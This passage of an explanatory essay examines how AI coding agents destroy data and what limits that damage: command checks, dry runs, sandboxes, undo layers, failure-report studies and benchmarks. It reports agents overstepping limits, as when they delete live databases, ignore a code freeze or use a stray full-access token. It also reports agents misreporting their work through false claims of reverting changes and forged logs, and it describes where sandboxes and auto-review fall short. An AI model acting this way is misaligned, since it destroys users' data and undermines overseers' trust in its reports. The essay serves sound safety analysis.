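The check also blocks some legitimate commands. Li gave ten models ten harmless tasks each, with nobody available to approve a refused command. The models completed 93 of the 100 tasks without the check and 74 with it.

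| Harmless tasks completed | Without ShellPlan | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Four of the ten tasks were designed to require shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so it should disrupt ordinary work less than it did these tasks. The leading models completed all six of the other tasks. They could usually rewrite a refused command in a simpler form, which smaller models often couldn't do. In a separate test, ShellPlan stopped 12 of 161 ordinary commands that only read files, and each of these would become another prompt if a user were present.

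### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. `git clean -n`, for instance, lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. Many PowerShell commands accept `-WhatIf`, including `Remove-Item`:

```
Remove-Item "old notes" -Recurse -WhatIf
```

With `-WhatIf`, PowerShell prints the full path of the folder it would delete and leaves the folder in place. By then it has processed the quotation marks, variables and wildcards, so the output shows the same target a real run would have. But the option works only in commands that support it. If PowerShell starts cmd.exe, an `rmdir` inside it still deletes the folder, so `-WhatIf` could not have previewed the Cursor accidents.

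`rm` has no dry run. An agent in Bash can get part of the benefit by printing the argument list:

```
printf '[%s]\n' rm -r old notes
```

This prints `[old]` and `[notes]` on separate lines, which exposes the missing quotation marks. The same method shows what a tilde or wildcard expands to, but not where a symbolic link leads. It isn't completely safe, because Bash still runs any program whose output the command inserts.

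A preview can also be out of date by the time the real command runs, like any check made in a separate call. Somebody has to read it, and only the agent can compare the names in it with what it meant, but a harness can't rely on the model to ask for a preview every time.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a running program can read, write or contact. The operating system checks each attempt to change a file after every shell and program has finished parsing the command, so the limits apply whichever kind of ambiguity produced the target. If a misread backslash makes `rmdir` target the root of a drive, the deletion fails wherever the sandbox forbids writing.

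OpenAI and Anthropic both build sandboxes into their coding agents. The defaults for Codex come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and those for Claude Code from Anthropic's documentation of its sandbox:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders | The working directory, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
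| Network | Off unless the user allows it | Through a proxy that limits which sites commands can reach |
| Windows without WSL2 | Yes | No, commands run without a sandbox |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the sandbox as protection even when planted instructions have taken over the agent. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while file-editing tools follow permission rules. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or the model judge decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without review. Users can turn these retries off.

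Windows needed more work. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen considered Windows' built-in isolation features but found them too narrow for an agent that uses many programs, too separate from the user's real files, or too risky for other software on the machine.

OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox from Windows permissions. Before a sandboxed program can change a file, Windows checks that both the account running the program and at least one identity on a short list have write permission. OpenAI created one of these identities, `sandbox-write`, and gave it write permission only in the workspace and any other folders the user has chosen. Codex can still read files almost anywhere.

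The list also includes Windows's general identity for everyone, so the sandbox can't fully protect a folder that already lets everyone write to it. Codex warns the user if it finds such a folder. OpenAI's *Windows* recommends a version of the sandbox that runs commands under separate user accounts and blocks the network with a firewall. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Codex can fall back on a simpler version that limits writing by the same method but has weaker control over the network.

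Neither company's sandbox can protect the project in the normal writable mode. An agent needs to change the project's files to do its work, and the operating system can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from a mistaken one. `rm -r old notes` would run normally in either sandbox. A deletion that starts at the root of a drive would leave folders outside the workspace intact but could still empty the workspace.

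The checks before a command are also weakest here. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that when Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent can review the request instead of the user. But actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. Claude Code's auto mode likewise approves most edits to project files without consulting the judge, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.

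Version control thus has to protect the project. Codex's sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only, so a stray deletion in the workspace can't destroy the saved history. OpenAI advises users to commit often and recommends a read-only sandbox for folders without version control. Git can restore committed work, but not edits made since the last commit or files it doesn't track, such as a photographer's originals or a folder of private notes.

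### Inspecting and undoing the effects

To protect such files, the system has to keep the old versions. A harness could move deleted files to the trash instead of erasing them, so they could be recovered whether the cause was a wrong folder name, a bad plan or a vague request. But this works only for deletions that go through the harness's own tool, not for a file that `move` or a shell redirection overwrites, or for a folder that cmd.exe deletes directly.

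A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. Some file systems, such as btrfs, can make one almost instantly because it shares all unchanged data with the live files. If the harness takes a snapshot before a risky command, the user can recover both deleted and overwritten files, whichever program changed them. Restoring the whole snapshot also discards any work done since, so to keep that work the user has to find the files the command changed and restore only those.

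In their shell design, NaSh, Gyawali and colleagues address both inspection and recovery. They begin with overlays, which containers also use. A command's changes go into a temporary layer above the real files, and the user later decides whether to apply or discard them. Other programs can't see the changes until the user applies them, and the user can't undo them afterward. File access also slows as layers pile up.

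Gyawali and colleagues propose to reverse this with an "inverse overlay". The command changes the real files immediately, and the system saves the old versions in a separate layer:

| | Overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Real files after the command | Unchanged | Changed |
| What the layer holds | New versions | Old versions |
| To keep the changes | Copy the layer to the real files | Discard the layer |
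| To undo them | Discard the layer | Copy the layer back |

The user can then undo a command much later without undoing everything after it. They can also choose which files to restore. The main limit is disk space, so the system may have to discard the oldest layers.

NaSh also turns the saved layer into a short summary of the files that a command created, deleted or modified. After `rm -rf old notes`, which prints nothing, the summary would list the current notes as deleted. In the Gemini CLI case, it would have shown what the `move` did to each file, so neither the agent nor the user would have had to guess from an empty folder.

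NaSh is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works in practice. Undoing one command can also conflict with later ones. If one command installs a program and the next installs an add-on for it, undoing only the first leaves the add-on without the program it needs. Gyawali and colleagues suggest using version numbers to detect when a later command has changed the same file, but conflicts like this one are harder to find. A layer of old files also cannot reverse a change on another computer. NaSh therefore blocks network access unless the user allows it, but an agent with that permission could still delete something on a server.

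## How much of the damage comes from the interface

The drive and home-directory deletions show that a misread command can destroy data, but not how often this happens compared with other causes. An agent with poor judgement or overly broad permissions can also destroy data when every program reads its commands correctly. If most of the destruction happens this way, better quoting and typed tools would prevent only a little of it.

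### What 547 failure reports contain

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sorted the failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. They collected 16,586 reports about 13 products and models, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on whether each report described a safety failure. This left 789 reports, of which human annotators confirmed 547. The study covers harm during ordinary work, not attacks.

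A report could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table lists the most common categories and two rarer ones that could involve misread commands. The last column is an inference from the definitions, because the study has no label for a misread command.

| Category | Reports | Share | Could an ambiguous command cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a user's constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% | Rarely |
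| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | Yes |
| Bypassing an access control | 100 | 18.3% | Rarely |
| Losing track of the state of the work | 89 | 16.3% | Sometimes, if a command depends on that state |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% | No |
| Forging evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 9.7% | No |
| Presenting unverified work as safe | 50 | 9.1% | No |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 8.0% | Rarely |
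| Breaking the operating system or deployment setup | 24 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Corrupting data | 10 | 1.8% | Yes |

Most constraint violations look like failures of judgement. For example, clearer command syntax would not have helped when a developer told Claude Code to add new code without modifying existing code, and the agent changed a configuration file anyway. The system then failed to start, and the agent falsely told the developer that it had reverted the change.

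Destructive operations are harder to interpret because the study defines them by their result, the permanent deletion of data, code or system files without authorisation. Its example is an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long session. An agent that ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a folder named `~` would get the same label. The 134 reports could therefore include many misread commands or almost none. Al Hasan and Biswas have published their annotated data, so others could check the commands in the reports that quote them.

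The example of corrupted data is an interface failure in a typed tool. The agent supplied the right text, but according to the report, Claude Code's tool for writing files damaged certain characters, turning box-drawing symbols into null bytes.

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned contributing factors. The most common was giving a user's constraint too little priority (44.6%), followed by not recognising that something was critical to security (25.8%) and inventing facts about the system (24.9%). Misconfigured tools and APIs (sets of operations that one program offers to others) came fourth, at 24.5%.

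The paper attributed nine of the 15 reports it examined to the model and six to the harness. The sample covered only the three most common factors, so it left out tool misconfiguration, the factor closest to interface faults. The paper's examples of harness faults are work outside the project and unauthorised operations, which have more to do with permissions than with parsing.

The study's selection of reports also made interface faults less likely to be counted. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six agent frameworks because the reports about them were mostly about tool-level and usage problems. That makes sense for research on how models behave, but it may have excluded some cases of misread commands. The study is good evidence that many failures don't involve ambiguous commands, but weak evidence about what causes deletions.

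### Overreach in controlled tasks

A benchmark avoids the problem of selective reporting, because researchers choose the tasks and record every run. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real software projects, in three groups:

- **Code generation:** write a function from its description.
- **File management:** delete a named file, find and delete a file that doesn't belong in its folder, or move a function to another file.
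- **System interaction:** run or test a function.

The tests covered three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also covered Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

To find unrequested changes to files, Do and colleagues compared each project before and after the run. They used a language model to classify, from the logs, whether the agent had altered the environment unnecessarily, for instance by installing packages. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 92.5% of a sample of 200 runs. The table gives the range across all ten combinations of harness and model, with Claude Code's figure in brackets.

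| Tasks | Changed unrelated files | Deleted files without being asked | Altered the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 0–3.2% (1.0%) | 0–0.5% (0%) | 0–10.0% (9.8%) |
| File management | 0–21.5% (8.0%) | 3.5–24.0% (12.0%) | 1.0–15.5% (11.0%) |
| System interaction | 0–30.0% (8.5%) | 0–3.5% (0%) | 0.5–53.0% (28.0%) |

Do and colleagues report that when agents had to find the file that didn't belong, some removed the wrong one without checking which files import which. In Sigdel and Baral's terms, such a call is valid but doesn't suit the task. When agents only had to run or test a function, some installed software or ran `git checkout`. Do and colleagues don't attribute any of these errors to misread commands.

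The harness still made a large difference. In file management, GPT-5 deleted files without being asked in 24% of runs with smolagents, 16.5% with OpenHands and 12% with Agno. In system interaction, Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the environment in 53% of runs with OpenHands, 11% with smolagents and 5% with Agno. The 5% figure is weak evidence that Agno is safer, because Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 97.5% of the tasks with it, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to cause damage.

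Do and colleagues trace OpenHands's high rates to its file tool, which keeps write access even when a task only requires reading. So the interface contributed to the damage by allowing more access than the task needed, not because its commands were ambiguous.

They then tested remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash in two of the harnesses. The table shows the average rate across all eleven kinds of misbehaviour the benchmark measures.

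| Remedy | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Five narrower tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Only the rules and tools that suit the task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

One of the narrower tools, for example, can edit only a single function. Do and colleagues conclude that agents need limits on what they can do more than they need advice. The evidence is less clear for unrequested deletions. In OpenHands, written rules lowered the rate from 7.0% to 4.5%, while the narrower tools alone lowered it only to 5.7%. The agents still had a shell and a general file editor, so they could bypass the narrower tools.

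### Two databases deleted by clear commands

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the service during a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When asked what had happened, the agent told Lemkin that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries returned nothing.

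Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that a program misread the command, and the freeze was a clear instruction. If the agent's explanation is right, an empty result may have contributed, since it can mean either that there is no data or that something is broken. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better recovery of earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these makes commands clearer, but separating the databases narrows the agent's permissions, so its poor judgement during development can't damage live data.

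The other deletion took place on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. Nine seconds later, the production database that customers relied on was gone, along with its backups.

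Railway agrees about the command. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request was properly authenticated and that the API treated it like a request from any other script. The operation was called `volumeDelete`, and its only field held the exact ID of one volume. The agent sent the call from a shell with escaped, nested quotation marks, much like the commands that emptied the Windows drives, but this time every program read them correctly.

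Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the deleted data, as Crane confirmed in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

### Why the reports can't settle the proportions

People report dramatic losses but rarely report ordinary clean-ups that worked. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their data lean towards visible, severe failures and can't show how risky any task is, because nobody counted the runs that went well. The number of category labels in their data rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. That could mean agents got worse or more people were using them.

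Incident databases don't provide the missing numbers either. The AI Incident Database files a new case under an existing entry if it involves the same causes, harms and AI system. One entry can therefore cover many events, so counting entries can undercount incidents, especially when a fault recurs in the same product.

The summaries in such databases can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an automated collection of AI incident news, describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data.

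Users may also describe an interface fault as disobedience. Someone who asked an agent to remove one folder and lost a drive knows that the agent deleted more than it was asked to, but may not know that two shells interpreted a backslash differently. Unless the user's report includes the command, a researcher can't tell whether the cause was disobedience or the interface.

The agents' own explanations don't fill this gap. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the PocketOS deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but the model wrote it after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the command and the token, which Railway confirms. Antigravity's explanation of its own deletion has the same weakness.

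The Replit agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. The GitHub study also has the weakness of relying on what models say, since Al Hasan and Biswas support some of the causes they identify with admissions that models made to users, such as "I was taking shortcuts".

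### Three ways to have saved one database

Whether the PocketOS call was ambiguous depends on how one describes the agent's intention. If it meant to delete the volume with that ID, the command did exactly what the agent meant. If it meant to delete a staging volume, as it later wrote, the call resolved to a target that it didn't intend, and nothing in the ID could have warned it. A change to the interface, the permissions or the agent's judgement could each have prevented the loss:

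| Change | What would have happened | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| The API requires the name of the environment as well as the volume's ID | The agent writes "staging", which doesn't match the volume, and gets an error | If the agent really believed that the volume belonged to staging |
| The token works only in staging | Railway refuses to delete a production volume | Whatever the agent believed, unless it finds a broader token |
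| The agent asks Crane about the credentials or looks up the volume first | It never sends the call | If the model does this every time |

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that every Railway token in effect gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

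Since any of the three changes could have been enough, dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% makes little sense. In the GitHub study, Al Hasan and Biswas assigned seven factors a total of 897 times to 547 reports, or about 1.6 per report, so the percentages of reports involving each factor also add up to more than 100%.

Accounts of an incident still tend to give only one cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the PocketOS deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and leaves out the full-access token stored on the disk. A developer who read only that account would look for a better model or a clearer prompt, and might leave such a token in place.

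A similar loss occurred three months later, in July 2026. The Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. The headline attributes the loss to the confusion, while the summary draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions.

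After the PocketOS case, Railway added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API, so that a user could undo them. The dashboard already had this delay, but the API had deleted volumes at once. This remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right.
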